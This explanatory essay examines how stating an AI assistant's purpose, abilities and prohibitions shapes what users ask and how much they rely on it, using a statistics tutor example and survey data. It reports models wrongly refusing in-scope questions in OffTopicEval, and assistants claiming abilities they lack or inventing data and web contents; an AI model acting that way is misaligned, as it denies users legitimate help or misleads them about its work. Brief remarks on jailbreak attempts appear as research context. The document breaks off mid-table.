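# Declaring an AI assistant's scope in advance, and its effect on what users ask

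## What it means to declare an assistant's scope

A scope declaration is a statement of what an AI assistant is for, what it can do or what it will not do, which people see before their first request. Companies, universities and public bodies put such statements on chatbots ranging from help desks to maths tutors. They usually hope that people will then bring the chatbot the requests it suits and take the others somewhere better, but whether people do so has to be tested.

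In an invented example, a university offers its students a chatbot for statistics coursework and has two greetings to choose from for the same software. One reads, "Hi! Ask me anything." The other reads, "Hi! I help with first-year statistics. I can explain methods and check your working. I sometimes slip on arithmetic, so check the numbers. I don't write graded assignments or give medical advice."

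A student working on a statistics problem set with a headache might have two questions, one about confidence intervals and one about how many painkillers she can safely take. Nothing in the open greeting discourages the second question. Under the scoped greeting, she might drop it, take it elsewhere, ask it anyway, or disguise it as a statistics exercise. These are effects on which requests people make. The scoped greeting might also lead her to recheck the arithmetic in an answer, which is an effect on how much people rely on the answers they get. A classmate who wants his graded assignment written for him might give up or look for a way around the rule. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others.

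### The parts of a declaration

The scoped greeting has four parts. "I help with first-year statistics" states a purpose. The line about explaining methods states a capability, the warning about arithmetic concerns reliability, and the last sentence is a prohibition.

An assistant's purpose can be narrower than its ability. The tutor probably runs on the same kind of model as a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. It could very likely answer the painkiller question, so the limit comes from its purpose, not its ability. Design advice has tended to focus on ability. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), a study of what people get wrong about AI coding helpers, returns to two older guidelines for designers, which are to make clear what the system can do and how well it can do it. Neither covers what the system is for or what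 it must not do. Clinicians in a study cited by Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) wanted to know at the outset what a model was good at, where it struggled and also what its makers had designed it to achieve.

A reliability statement on its own is a disclaimer that answers may be wrong or that the user should check them. It excludes no request, so there is little reason to expect it to change what people ask. It is meant to reduce overreliance, which means accepting or acting on an AI's output when it is wrong or beyond what the system can do reliably. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behaviour, not an attitude. A student who distrusts an AI tutor but copies its wrong answer has still overrelied. They also worry that language models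 can do so many things that they falsely appear competent at everything, and they list opening statements about a model's goals and limits among the possible remedies.

Designers can put this information in several places. A name such as "StatsTutor" conveys purpose. A greeting has room for all four parts if each is short. Example prompts, the sample questions a user can click on, illustrate capability but not its limits. A tutorial has room to show typical mistakes. The introduction, tutorial or examples a user sees before or during first use are called onboarding. Prohibitions are mostly in the terms of use, which people can accept without reading. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of how users regard the hidden instructions behind chatbots, mocked up displays of those instructions at first use, at the start of a new session or chat, when the model changes, in the settings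 and when a particular behaviour occurs. A notice shown when a behaviour occurs comes too late to declare the scope for the request that triggered it.

All of these can change the user's mental model, a working idea of what the system is, what it can do and how it will respond. People who get no explanation tend to experiment, as Bansal and colleagues note, and can end up with an incomplete or wrong picture. Asking the assistant directly can also mislead them. Some of the programmers in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* asked whether their assistant could run code or make pictures, and assistants sometimes claimed abilities they lacked. The paper therefore recommends listing an assistant's abilities outside the chat, such as in a row of icons or a standard "specs sheet".

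A declaration of scope can be too long or too short. Model cards, in which developers describe a model's intended uses and test results, can be far too long for a casual user; the one for GPT-4 ran to more than 60 pages. But a short statement can be true and still mislead. When Bansal and colleagues asked ChatGPT to chart a well-known dataset, it plotted simulated data instead. It could browse the web, but not from the command line where it was running its code. Telling users that it "can browse the web" would have been accurate but unhelpful. Capabilities also change, so even a good declaration becomes outdated.

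Framing means describing the same system in different words, for example as a tool, an expert or a companion. It can change a user's mental model of the system without adding information about its scope. Assistants named "StatsTutor" and "StatsBuddy" could have the same limits but attract different questions. An experimenter who changes both the name and the list of limits will not know which one affected what users asked.

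### Declaration and enforcement

A declaration affects users before they make a request, while enforcement is how the system handles an out-of-scope request, meaning one that the declaration excludes or does not cover. The system can refuse the request, redirect it or answer it anyway. Researchers sometimes divide these responses further. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, distinguishes between a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons and a redirection towards related information.

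The help desk in *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) is a clear example of enforcing scope. It serves scientists who deposit structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the shapes of biological molecules. Before the system looks anything up, a language model labels each message as on-topic or off-topic, and the system declines sales pitches, job applications and spam. If a message gets through but the documentation doesn't cover it, the model is instructed to say so and point the person to other help. The system does all this after a message arrives, regardless of what the sender read beforehand.

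An assistant's scope can also be enforced without being declared. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a developer who instructs an assistant to provide recipes and culinary advice. When a user asks for the latest sports news, the approved reply steers the conversation back to cooking. OpenAI notes that users may not know such instructions exist. If this user saw no description of the app, they first learned of its scope from the refusal.

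In the reverse case, a scope is declared but the system barely enforces it. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) used written instructions to turn language models into 21 single-purpose assistants, then asked them 3,351 plainly off-topic factual questions. Three of the more capable models failed to refuse about 12% of these on average. In English, the largest Qwen-3 model refused 99%, while a small Llama-3.1 model refused only 25%. Gemma-3 (27B) and Mistral (24B) each wrongly refused more than a quarter of the questions within their scope. These are open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do better. The test involved no human users, so it measures only enforcement, but it shows that the same written scope can produce very different behaviour in different models.

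Suppose the university introduces the scoped greeting and an off-topic filter on the same day, and off-topic requests fall by half. The filter could have caused the drop on its own. A student whose painkiller question is refused learns not to ask another. If the analysts count only the messages that the tutor answered, the filter also removes off-topic requests from the data. The filter could also raise the count, because some people rephrase a refused request and try again.

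A study can attribute a change in what users ask to the declaration only if enforcement is the same for people who saw it and people who did not. A stronger design shows the declaration to half the users and, within each half, turns the filter that enforces the scope on for some and off for others. Each user's first message to the assistant is especially informative because they have not yet learned anything from its replies.

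### How the mix of requests moves

The request distribution is the share of requests in each category, such as homework help, medical advice or off-topic chat. It can change because different people use the assistant, because the same people ask for different things, or because they word the same need differently.

The mix of people using an assistant can change a lot. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, compared conversations on its consumer app from November 2025 and February 2026. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. The company attributes part of the change to students being on winter break and to an influx of casual new users. An analyst who had rewritten the app's greeting in December could easily have credited the new greeting with the whole shift. Personal matters also made up 38% of conversations among people who had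 signed up a year earlier, against 44% among the newest users. That gap is not clear evidence that people change with practice, because early adopters were a distinctive group and those who gave up are missing from the data. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that the mix of work tasks changes on nights and weekends, and its sample period also included tax filing deadlines.

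To find out whether the same people ask for different things, researchers have to follow individuals over time or randomly assign greetings after people arrive. Rewording is harder to detect. If the student types her painkiller question as an exercise about an adult taking 500 mg tablets, a classifier may label it as statistics and count it as a success. Her need has not changed, but her question now omits the one detail that might have made the assistant answer carefully, which is that a real person is about to take the tablets.

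### Who decides what is appropriate

Several parties can judge what is "safer" or "more appropriate". In law, the provider's own words matter. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which sets out the definitions in the EU's AI Act, ties a system's "intended purpose" to the provider's instructions for use, its sales materials and statements, and its technical documentation. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from human behaviour one could reasonably expect. The painkiller question arguably fits this definition, and declaring a predictable use out of scope does not by itself make it unforeseeable.

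Model developers and the businesses that build on their models decide the rest between them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of rules that nobody can override and a larger set of adjustable defaults. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic lets a business restrict the model to a core use case, but asks Claude to use judgement about requests that the business neither covered nor excluded. For example, a customer-service assistant for one software product can typically help with a general coding question, because the business would probably want that. An out-of-scope request is therefore not necessarily harmful, and a researcher who scores every such request as a failure is using the provider's commercial boundary as a measure of safety.

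The student might judge things differently again. Her headache question may have been the most important one she had that night, and a declaration that keeps her from asking a statistics tutor helps her only if she then finds a better source. A declaration can also deter requests that the tutor should get. Someone with a question about designing a survey may decide that it isn't "first-year statistics" and never ask. Anthropic holds that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe, and it wants Claude to tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look elsewhere. OpenAI expects developers who restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors. Both positions rest on the observation that people who do not get help tend to leave.

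### Counting what disappears

The result depends heavily on what one counts, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the university splits its students at random into two equal groups, gives each group one of the greetings, and counts requests for a month.

| | Open greeting | Scoped greeting |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 800 |
| Out-of-scope requests | 100 | 60 |
| In-scope requests | 900 | 740 |
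| Out-of-scope share | 10% | 7.5% |

Out-of-scope requests fell by 40%, from 100 to 60, but their share of all requests fell by a quarter because total requests also fell, from 1,000 to 800. With the old mix, 80 of the 800 requests would have been out of scope, so half of the drop of 40 corresponds to lower overall use and half to a change in the mix. The scoped group also made 160 fewer in-scope requests, four times the drop in out-of-scope requests. A university that wanted its students to practise statistics might think the loss of in-scope requests outweighs the reduction in out-of-scope ones.

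Displacement occurs when a user takes a request to another assistant instead. If students took 30 of the 40 missing out-of-scope requests to some other chatbot, the net reduction would be 10, but the university's logs would still show 40 fewer requests. Most people can switch easily. In the survey behind *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 170 active users had an average of 2.83 AI chat platforms each, and only 17.6% used just one. Attachment can make moving harder, though few students will be that attached to a statistics tutor. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) follows users of companion apps in China whose services were disrupted during a change of regulation. Some tried to rebuild their companion on another platform, and one of them felt that the result was someone different.

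Displacement can leave users better off. A general-purpose assistant may give a better answer about painkillers than a tutor instructed to stick to statistics. But if someone determined to do harm takes a request to a less guarded assistant, displacement has prevented nothing.

Interviews and surveys can show what people believe an assistant is for and what they think they would ask it, though people are often poor judges of their own future behaviour. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a greeting on the requests that follow, but the participants are usually recruited, work on a task someone else chose, and cannot switch to a rival product. Field trials with random assignment come closest to answering the university's question, provided that enforcement is the same in both groups and someone checks where the missing requests went. Logs record what large numbers of people typed,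 but not why they typed it or what they decided to leave out or take elsewhere. A reported incident shows that a failure can happen under a declared scope, but not how often it does.

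## Why a stated purpose might change what people ask

Students might respond for different reasons when the statistics tutor's greeting states its scope. Some might learn that the tutor can't do something they had assumed it could. Others might take "I help with first-year statistics" as a cue about what kind of conversation to have, trust the tutor more because it sounds specialised, or want a finished assignment more because the tutor won't write one. The reason affects how the greeting should be written. Correcting beliefs requires different wording from suggesting a role, and if refusing a request makes students want it more, a list of limits will backfire.

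### Beliefs about what is possible

People seldom ask a machine for something they think it cannot do. The simplest explanation is that stating an assistant's purpose changes what users think it can do, and therefore what they ask for.

Designers often describe the underlying problem using two terms from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. The gulf of execution is the gap between wanting something and knowing how to make a device do it. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of understanding what the device did in response. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, finds both gulfs in everything from door handles to the newest software. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman discuss them in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* in relation to programs that let people work on visible objects on a screen. The menus in such a program also declare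 its scope, so someone who opens a photo editor and sees "rotate" and "crop" does not look for a currency converter there.

An open text box makes a system easier to operate, because users only need to write a sentence, but it also removes the menu of options. The box looks the same whether the system can search the web or only discuss cooking. In *Revisiting habitability in conversational systems*, Kocaballi, Coiera and Berkovsky argue that conversational systems are inherently bad at indicating what they can do. In a preliminary study for *Texterial* (2026), a project on writing tools, people were unsure what a model could do and what to expect from it because they poorly understood how language models work.

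*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) proposes that language models require a third term, the gulf of envisioning. This is the distance between a person's initial intention and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with it. For example, someone who wants a retirement toast and types "Write a toast for Taylor" may not realise that the model could work to a five-minute limit or add a joke about golf (a capability gap), may not know how to phrase such requests (an instruction gap), and may have no clear idea of a good toast against which to judge the result (an intentionality gap).

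A scope declaration mostly addresses the capability gap. A student who reads "I can check your working" might paste in a calculation she would otherwise have kept to herself. Example prompts could have the same effect, though Subramonyam and colleagues thought the ones on ChatGPT's landing page at the time were too coarse to help people form a concrete plan. They also note that people tend to fixate on the first examples they see. If all the tutor's sample questions are about confidence intervals, students may ask many questions about those and few about sampling.

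Chat logs give this account some support. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* draws on logs from a free chatbot that could handle only text and had no web access. It identifies 450 programming conversations in which people seemed to expect an ability the chatbot lacked, and in 221 of them that ability was web access. Of the internet addresses behind those 221 conversations, 18% were the source of more than one. Requests for pictures and other non-text output came from 62 addresses, none of which was the source of more than one such conversation in the sample. The chatbot explicitly refused in 63% of the conversations about non-text output but in only 25% of the web ones, where it could invent a page's contents and the user might not notice. People may have stopped asking for pictures because the failure was obvious, but they may also have given up on the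 chatbot altogether, and the logs can't distinguish between these explanations.

If beliefs drive requests, telling users that an assistant lacks an ability should reduce requests for it from the first message, especially where failure is hard to see. It should also reduce one kind of overreliance. Bansal and colleagues warn that people who poorly understand an AI agent may give it tasks it cannot complete. But if beliefs drive requests, there is little reason to expect a stated limit on the assistant's purpose to have much effect. A student who knows that the tutor runs on a general-purpose model already believes it could answer her painkiller question, and "I don't give medical advice" doesn't change that belief.

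It is less clear how long such an effect would last. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied the opening messages of about 140,000 sessions with the same free chatbot, from 2023 and 2024, and separated each request from the phrasing around it. Within about five sessions, regular users had settled on two to four ways of phrasing their requests, but they kept making new kinds of request, roughly two for every three sessions. People who wrote "can you" in their first five sessions used it in 23% of later ones, compared with 2% for everyone else. These are correlations, although the difference persisted when the researchers accounted for users' individual habits. They suggest that a greeting could have a lasting effect on how people phrase their requests, while its effect on what they ask for fades.

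### Staying within bounds

Designers of early question-answering programs faced a harder version of the problem, because their programs understood only a fraction of English. Watt (1968), in *Habitability*, called a restricted language "habitable" if people could say what they wanted in it without straying into sentences the program did not allow. He noted that a program could not accept every English sentence appropriate to an interesting subject, because there are too many of them.

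More flexibility does not necessarily make a system easier to use. *Is Spoken Language All-or-Nothing?* (2016), a paper on talking machines, describes usability rising with flexibility until people no longer know what they can and cannot say, at which point it collapses. A system that understands ten commands is easy to learn and one that understands everything needs no learning, but systems between these extremes are harder to use.

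Modern language models accept almost any wording, so much of the old difficulty of phrasing requests has gone. Users can still have difficulty knowing which services a system offers, a problem that Hone and Baber (2001) place at the semantic level in *Designing habitable dialogues for speech-based interaction with computers*. In their example, home banking customers expect to ask about balances and transfers, but not to order a pizza. Users may ask for a service that doesn't exist, or never ask for one that does because they don't know about it.

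A good declaration should therefore reduce out-of-scope requests and encourage unusual requests that are in scope. This depends on whether people can tell what is in scope, as most can with banking. When the boundary is less clear, as with whether the survey-design question counts as "first-year statistics", habitability predicts that people will also make fewer in-scope requests.

Hone and Baber's experiments concerned permitted words more than permitted services, but they are relevant to where a declaration should go. People still made several kinds of error with a voice-operated cash machine that displayed its vocabulary on a screen. Callers to a spoken home-banking service made fewer errors after hearing a menu of options than after an open question such as "What service do you require?", and they rated the menu version easier to use. People may find information easier to apply when they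 receive it just as they are about to speak than when it is displayed elsewhere.

These tests left out the semantic level because experimenters usually assign participants their tasks. Such an experiment can measure errors and trust, but not the mix of requests people would make on their own.

### The role and the conversation it invites

Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA, one of the first chatbots, matched keywords in what a person typed and turned the sentence around. One of its rules would turn "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you". In *ELIZA*, the paper that introduced the program, Weizenbaum reported that it worked best when he first told people to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist, which declared its scope without listing any abilities or limits.

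Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview for ELIZA because it is one of the few conversations in which one party can plausibly claim to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. The same reply from a travel agent would sound absurd. Weizenbaum later gave an interviewer a similar explanation involving San Francisco's fishing fleet. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) cautions against taking that later account at face value, because the 1966 paper's title describes ELIZA as a program for studying communication between people and machines.

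Whatever Weizenbaum intended, the instruction steered users towards subjects ELIZA could handle, since people rarely ask a psychiatrist for facts such as train times. It also led them to read vague replies generously. Weizenbaum did not test these effects experimentally, and he listed the effect of the initial instruction among the questions for future work.

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, give the example of an administrative assistant, whom we expect to know our calendar but not an obscure recipe. A two-word role like this implies a whole set of skills and limits, and the designer doesn't choose all of them. A name like "StatsBuddy" might attract questions about loneliness because "Buddy" suggests a friend. The belief account doesn't explain such questions if the listed limits stay the same, so changing only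 the name can help separate the two explanations.

### Expectation against experience

Once the assistant has replied, users can compare the answer with what they expected. Khadpe and colleagues describe two theories of how users react. According to assimilation theory, people adjust their perception of the answer to match their expectations and don't notice the difference. According to contrast theory, people mainly notice the difference, so an ordinary answer disappoints them after a grand promise and pleases them after a modest one.

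Suppose the tutor introduces itself as an expert in statistics and then gives a mediocre explanation of p-values. If assimilation occurs, the student will overrate the explanation, ask harder questions next and check the answers less. If contrast occurs, she will be disappointed and may ask only for simple things from then on, or stop using the tutor. Interview studies that Khadpe and colleagues cite found a similar retreat among users of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, who fell back on menial tasks after repeatedly running into the assistants' limits.

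The theories also differ on disclaimers. Under assimilation, a student who reads that the tutor "sometimes slips on arithmetic" will see its work as less reliable than it is, and she may stay cautious. Under contrast, the warning lowers her expectations, so every correct answer exceeds them, and her trust may grow until she stops checking. Neither theory explains much about the first message, because a student writes it before she has seen any of the tutor's work. Khadpe and colleagues tested the theories against each other by changing only the description of an assistant.

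### How much of a notice gets through

All of these explanations assume that users take in the declaration. Researchers who study safety warnings on products and in workplaces commonly describe a series of stages in which people see a warning, read it, understand it, believe it and act on it. A failure at any stage can keep the warning from working.

Some invented pass rates show how quickly this adds up. Each percentage applies to the students who passed the stage before.

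| Stage | Pass rate | Students left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| See the greeting | 80% | 800 |
| Read it | 50% | 400 |
| Understand it | 80% | 320 |
| Believe it | 70% | 224 |
| Act on it | 60% | 134 |

Each stage loses at most half of the students who reach it, but only about 13% get through every stage. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 students would otherwise have made an out-of-scope request, and they are as attentive as everyone else. About 13 of them would drop the request. In a trial with 1,000 students in each group, the expected number making out-of-scope requests would then be 100 without the stated purpose and 87 with it, and chance alone often produces a gap of that size. A small trial that finds no effect may therefore have missed a real one.

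By the same arithmetic, a redesign that showed every student the greeting would raise the final number from 134 to 168. Raising the share who read it from 50% to 80% instead would bring the number to 215. A name such as "StatsTutor" has an advantage over a greeting because almost everyone who sees it reads it.

It is harder to use design to make users believe a message and act on it. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* cites a study in which beginning programmers assumed that AI-generated code was correct even after researchers told them it might contain bugs. The programmers had received the warning, so the failure was in believing it or acting on it.

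Repetition makes this worse, because people stop noticing a message that never changes. If only 20% of students still see the greeting on their tenth visit, the 134 falls to 34. This habituation should weaken disclaimers faster than statements of purpose. A student needs to learn only once that the tutor is for statistics, and she can remember it without rereading the greeting, but she needs to recall the warning about arithmetic each time she gets an answer.

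### The effect of being told no

Even when users read and understand a notice, it can lead them to ask for what it rules out. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel someone is taking away a freedom want it back and may do the forbidden thing to recover it, a response called reactance. It should be strongest when the freedom matters to the person and the wording is heavy-handed. A student who used the tutor to draft assignments last term should therefore be more prone to it under the new greeting than a newcomer, who has lost nothing.

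Reactance predicts that a blunt "You must not ask for graded work" will provoke more requests for graded work than "I'm here to help you practise". Reactance can also cause displacement, where users open another assistant to regain the freedom to ask.

A list of prohibitions can fail even if it annoys nobody, because people can learn from it what to try. The classmate who wants his assignment written may have thought the tutor was little more than a calculator. When he reads "I don't write graded assignments", he learns that other students have probably asked and that the software may well be able to do it. Someone bent on misuse could use a detailed list of forbidden topics to choose what to ask for.

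The two explanations call for different remedies. Softer wording should reduce reactance, but it doesn't stop a list of excluded requests from giving people ideas. To prevent that, the designer has to describe the scope without listing exclusions, as in "I stick to first-year statistics", which rules out the same requests without naming any. Jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get round an assistant's rules) after a disclosure could come from either cause, so just counting them in a trial doesn't show which one was responsible.

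### Trust inside the declared scope

People tend to trust what specialists say about their own field. A student who reads "I help with first-year statistics" may suppose that someone built and tested the tutor for that purpose, though it may be no better at statistics than a general-purpose assistant. If the label raises her trust, she will bring it more and harder statistics questions and check the answers less.

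A declaration could then improve the mix of requests while worsening overreliance. In the invented comparison of the two greetings, the open one drew 900 in-scope requests in a month and the scoped one 740. Suppose the tutor gets 10% of these wrong under either greeting. Students with the open greeting receive 90 wrong answers and, if they accept 30% unchecked, act on 27. Students with the scoped greeting receive 74, but if the specialist label raises the share they accept unchecked to 50%, they act on 37.

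The scoped greeting also contains a warning about arithmetic, which should have the opposite effect. A university that tested only the complete greeting might find no change in reliance because the effects of the label and the warning had cancelled out. It would have to test the two separately to detect this.

### What each explanation predicts

Several of these mechanisms could operate at once, and different people could be affected by different ones. Timing helps distinguish them, because beliefs, roles and prohibitions can all affect a user's first message, whereas assimilation and contrast can only occur after the assistant has replied at least once.

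| Mechanism | Predicted effect on requests | Predicted effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Mental models | Fewer requests for abilities that users learn are missing; little change if they know the system could help | Less reliance on abilities the system lacks |
| Habitability | Fewer out-of-scope and more unusual in-scope requests if the boundary is clear; lost in-scope requests if it is fuzzy | No clear prediction |
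| Conversational role | A shift towards what people would bring to a human in that role, even with the same listed limits | More generous reading of vague answers |
| Assimilation | More and harder requests after a grand promise | Higher after a grand promise, lower after a disclaimer |
| Contrast | Fewer and simpler requests once a grand promise disappoints | Lower after disappointment; rising with use after a disclaimer |
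| Warning stages | A small change, larger if the notice is short and prominent | A small change that fades with repetition |
| Reactance | More forbidden requests, or displacement, after blunt wording | No clear prediction |
| Prohibitions as information | More attempts at whatever the list names, regardless of tone | No clear prediction |
| Specialist label | More and harder in-scope requests | Higher inside the declared scope |

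## Interviews and surveys on what users think assistants are for

If people's beliefs about an assistant shape what they ask it, designers need to know where those beliefs come from. In interviews, people mostly describe trial and error, along with habits from other software or from talking to people.

### Trial, failure and retreat

Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 regular users of voice assistants such as Apple's Siri for *Like Having a Really bad PA* in the winter of 2014–15. Half said they did not know what their assistant could do. All but one had begun by playing with it, such as by looking for funny replies the programmers had hidden. Playing taught them some of what it would respond to, but it also raised their expectations. One woman was surprised that Siri struggled with her requests after it had "nailed the jokes".

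Users learned more from failures. After an assistant had failed at an important task, usually two to six times, people made up their minds about it. One man gave up on having Siri book cinema tickets, and others wouldn't let their assistants make phone calls in case they rang the wrong person. They kept using them for the weather, alarms and reminders. Luger and Sellen found that people with little technical knowledge started with higher expectations, tended to blame themselves when a request failed, and then experimented less. People who knew how hard speech recognition is expected less and kept trying other wordings. The range of requests therefore narrowed without any declared scope, by an amount that depended on the user's patience as well as on what the assistant could do.

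*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites work reporting a similar split among users of language models. People with a computing background or long experience took a nonsensical answer for an error and carried on, while novices thought the model had produced it of its own accord and found it uncanny.

People thought Siri had more of a personality than Google Now. Google Now's users treated it mostly as a voice-operated search engine and didn't expect any wider intelligence from it. Luger and Sellen thought these users' expectations were more accurate, which might suggest that a plain purpose helps. But only five of the 14 participants used Google Now, and two of those also used Siri. One of the other three complained, "The things it can do are so broad that I just feel lost," and wished it had given him a few examples.

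Everyone in the sample still used an assistant, so the interviews left out people who had given up on them. These assistants' failures were also easier to notice than answers a language model makes up, because the assistants typically misheard a word or fell back on a web search.

### Facing an empty box

Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, watched 15 people use a chatbot to look for health information. The researchers built the chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4o and made it look like an ordinary general-purpose assistant. Each participant talked aloud while working through two of six invented scenarios, on problems such as migraines, insomnia and high blood pressure.

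Nine of the 15 participants had trouble knowing how to begin or what detail to give, and eight said that the empty text box left them uncertain. One wondered whether to start with some symptoms or an entire medical history. Previous experience with chatbots did not remove the uncertainty. Participants had expected some health-specific guidance, such as template prompts showing what to disclose and when. Without it, four relied on the questions their doctors usually ask, such as when a symptom began and how severe it is.

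A statement of purpose would not have helped these people much, because they already knew they were there to ask about health. They needed example prompts to show them what a good health question looks like, which a list of exclusions cannot do.

Five participants wanted to test the chatbot before telling it anything personal. They first asked questions such as "what are migraines?", compared the replies with what they already knew, and held back further details if the replies seemed wrong. Four others gave no personal details and asked only broad questions, for instance about healthy sleep habits.

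In a log, all of these would look like harmless requests for general information. A university comparing two greetings might see an increase in such requests as a sign of safer use, although some of the students would be working up to a personal question and others would have settled for a vaguer answer to protect their privacy. First messages are still the best place to look for the effect of a greeting, but some people use them to test the assistant before making the request they came to make.

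The participants were also acting out symptoms from a scenario while a researcher watched by video, so people with real symptoms might disclose more or less than they did. Ramesh and colleagues chose the 15 to differ in age, education and experience with AI, so nine out of 15 is a poor estimate for the public. However, watching the participants revealed a difficulty that a questionnaire had missed. They struggled to write a first message, even though they had rated their awareness and control of their own thinking at an average of 16 out of 19.

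### Expectations from other software

People also judge a new assistant by the ones they have used. All the participants in *Behavior Latticing* (2026), a project on inferring users' motivations from their behaviour, used language models frequently. One thought the actions a new agent proposed would be helpful, but her experience with other systems made her doubt it could carry them out.

The programming chats in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* may show the same habit leading people to expect too much. In 84 of them, people asked a text-only chatbot to run code or report its output. ChatGPT could run Python from 2023, at first as an option for paying subscribers, so anyone who had used that feature could reasonably have expected it from a similar chat box. One user, who suspected that the chatbot had made up its "random" numbers, remarked that "some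 models seem to want to use Python for everything". In five other conversations, people typed "clear", as they might in a command-line program, and the chatbot never told them that no such command existed.

The researchers had only the logs, so they could not ask these people what they had been thinking. Some may just have asked in case it worked. But if people do carry expectations over from one assistant to another, a student will expect the statistics tutor to be like ChatGPT, and the tutor's greeting will be most useful if it describes how the two differ.

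### What people already ask about their health

Many people are used to asking chatbots about their health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, conducted in June 2026. Of these adults, 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons, including 25% who used them to diagnose symptoms and 15% who used them to help decide whether to see a doctor. In the same survey, 51% of adults used chatbots for any purpose (Pew Research Center, 2026), so about two in three chatbot users bring them health questions.

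A poll by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, gave similar results a few months earlier. Of 1,343 US adults, 32% had asked an AI tool about their physical or mental health in the past year, and 16% had used one to help decide whether to seek care for a physical problem.

The figures were much lower two years earlier, at least in Australia. *More people are asking generative AI questions about their health* (Ayre, Cvejic and McCaffery, 2025) reports that 9.9% of more than 2,000 Australians surveyed in June 2024 had asked ChatGPT a health question in the previous six months. Of those, 61% had asked at least one question that would usually require clinical advice, such as what their symptoms meant. The American and Australian figures don't form a clear trend, because the Australian survey covered only ChatGPT and only six months of use.

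Estimates also depend on how researchers find their respondents. HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey of more than 5,500 US adults, conducted in late 2025, in which a quarter used AI for health information. In *Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?*, Reading Turchioe, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) found a share of 63% among 574 Americans aged 50 and over, although this age group uses chatbots less than younger adults do. They recruited their sample through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and people who sign up for online studies are probably more willing than most to try a chatbot.

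Why people ask about health matters more to a designer than exactly what share of them do. In the Pew survey, 28% of adults said they used chatbots for health information because it was quick, 22% because it was cheap or free, and 18% because they were uncomfortable talking about the subject. In KFF's poll, 38% of people under 30 who used AI for health information said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. PBS spoke to an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week and regularly asks ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot whether an ailment is worth taking time off for a doctor's appointment.

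If the greeting said "I don't give medical advice", she would still be just as short of time, and she might well ask anyway or ask another chatbot. Adding the number of a nurse helpline, such as the free Australian one that Ayre and colleagues recommend, would at least give her somewhere else to ask.

### Doubts that don't stop people asking

People who have doubts about a chatbot often use it anyway. In KFF's poll, 41% of those who had asked AI about their health had also given it personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes. Of these people, 65% said they were concerned about the privacy of that information, though only a quarter were very concerned. A survey of 735 adults in western Saudi Arabia, *Public knowledge, attitudes, and perceptions of the use of ChatGPT for self-diagnosis*, found that participants had good awareness of ChatGPT's limitations and that 66.3%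 of them used it for health.

Pew's figures on loneliness are weaker evidence of this pattern, because the critics and the users could be different people. About half of adults under 30 (49%) thought that chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, yet younger adults are also more likely than older ones to use chatbots for emotional support. KFF's figure doesn't have this problem, because it measures worry among the same people who handed over their records.

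In KFF's poll, 69% of people who had asked AI about their physical health trusted it at least a fair amount for health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. Trust may have led people to ask, or good experiences may have led them to trust it. If good experiences mostly explain the difference, a disclaimer that lowered trust would not necessarily reduce requests.

### Reading a notice and acting on it

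There is little direct evidence on whether people read an assistant's introduction or terms. Luger and Sellen's two most committed users looked for information about Siri because they had serious uses for it, and one of them found out what it could do by "poking online". *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* cites interviews in which software developers said they had learned what their tools could do partly from other users. These accounts suggest that people seek out an assistant's abilities when they have a reason to, but they don't show how many people read a greeting that appears on the screen unprompted, so the 50% in the invented table of warning stages could be far too high or too low.

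In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making people look at the educational material. Their trial involved 592 Australian adults without a university education who had used ChatGPT in the past six months. The researchers randomly assigned them to a short animation about the risks of asking ChatGPT health questions, a set of images with the same messages, or no lesson. Participants then rated how likely they would be to use ChatGPT in seven situations, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try).

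| Average intention to ask | Animation | Images | No lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk questions, such as what a blood test measures | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
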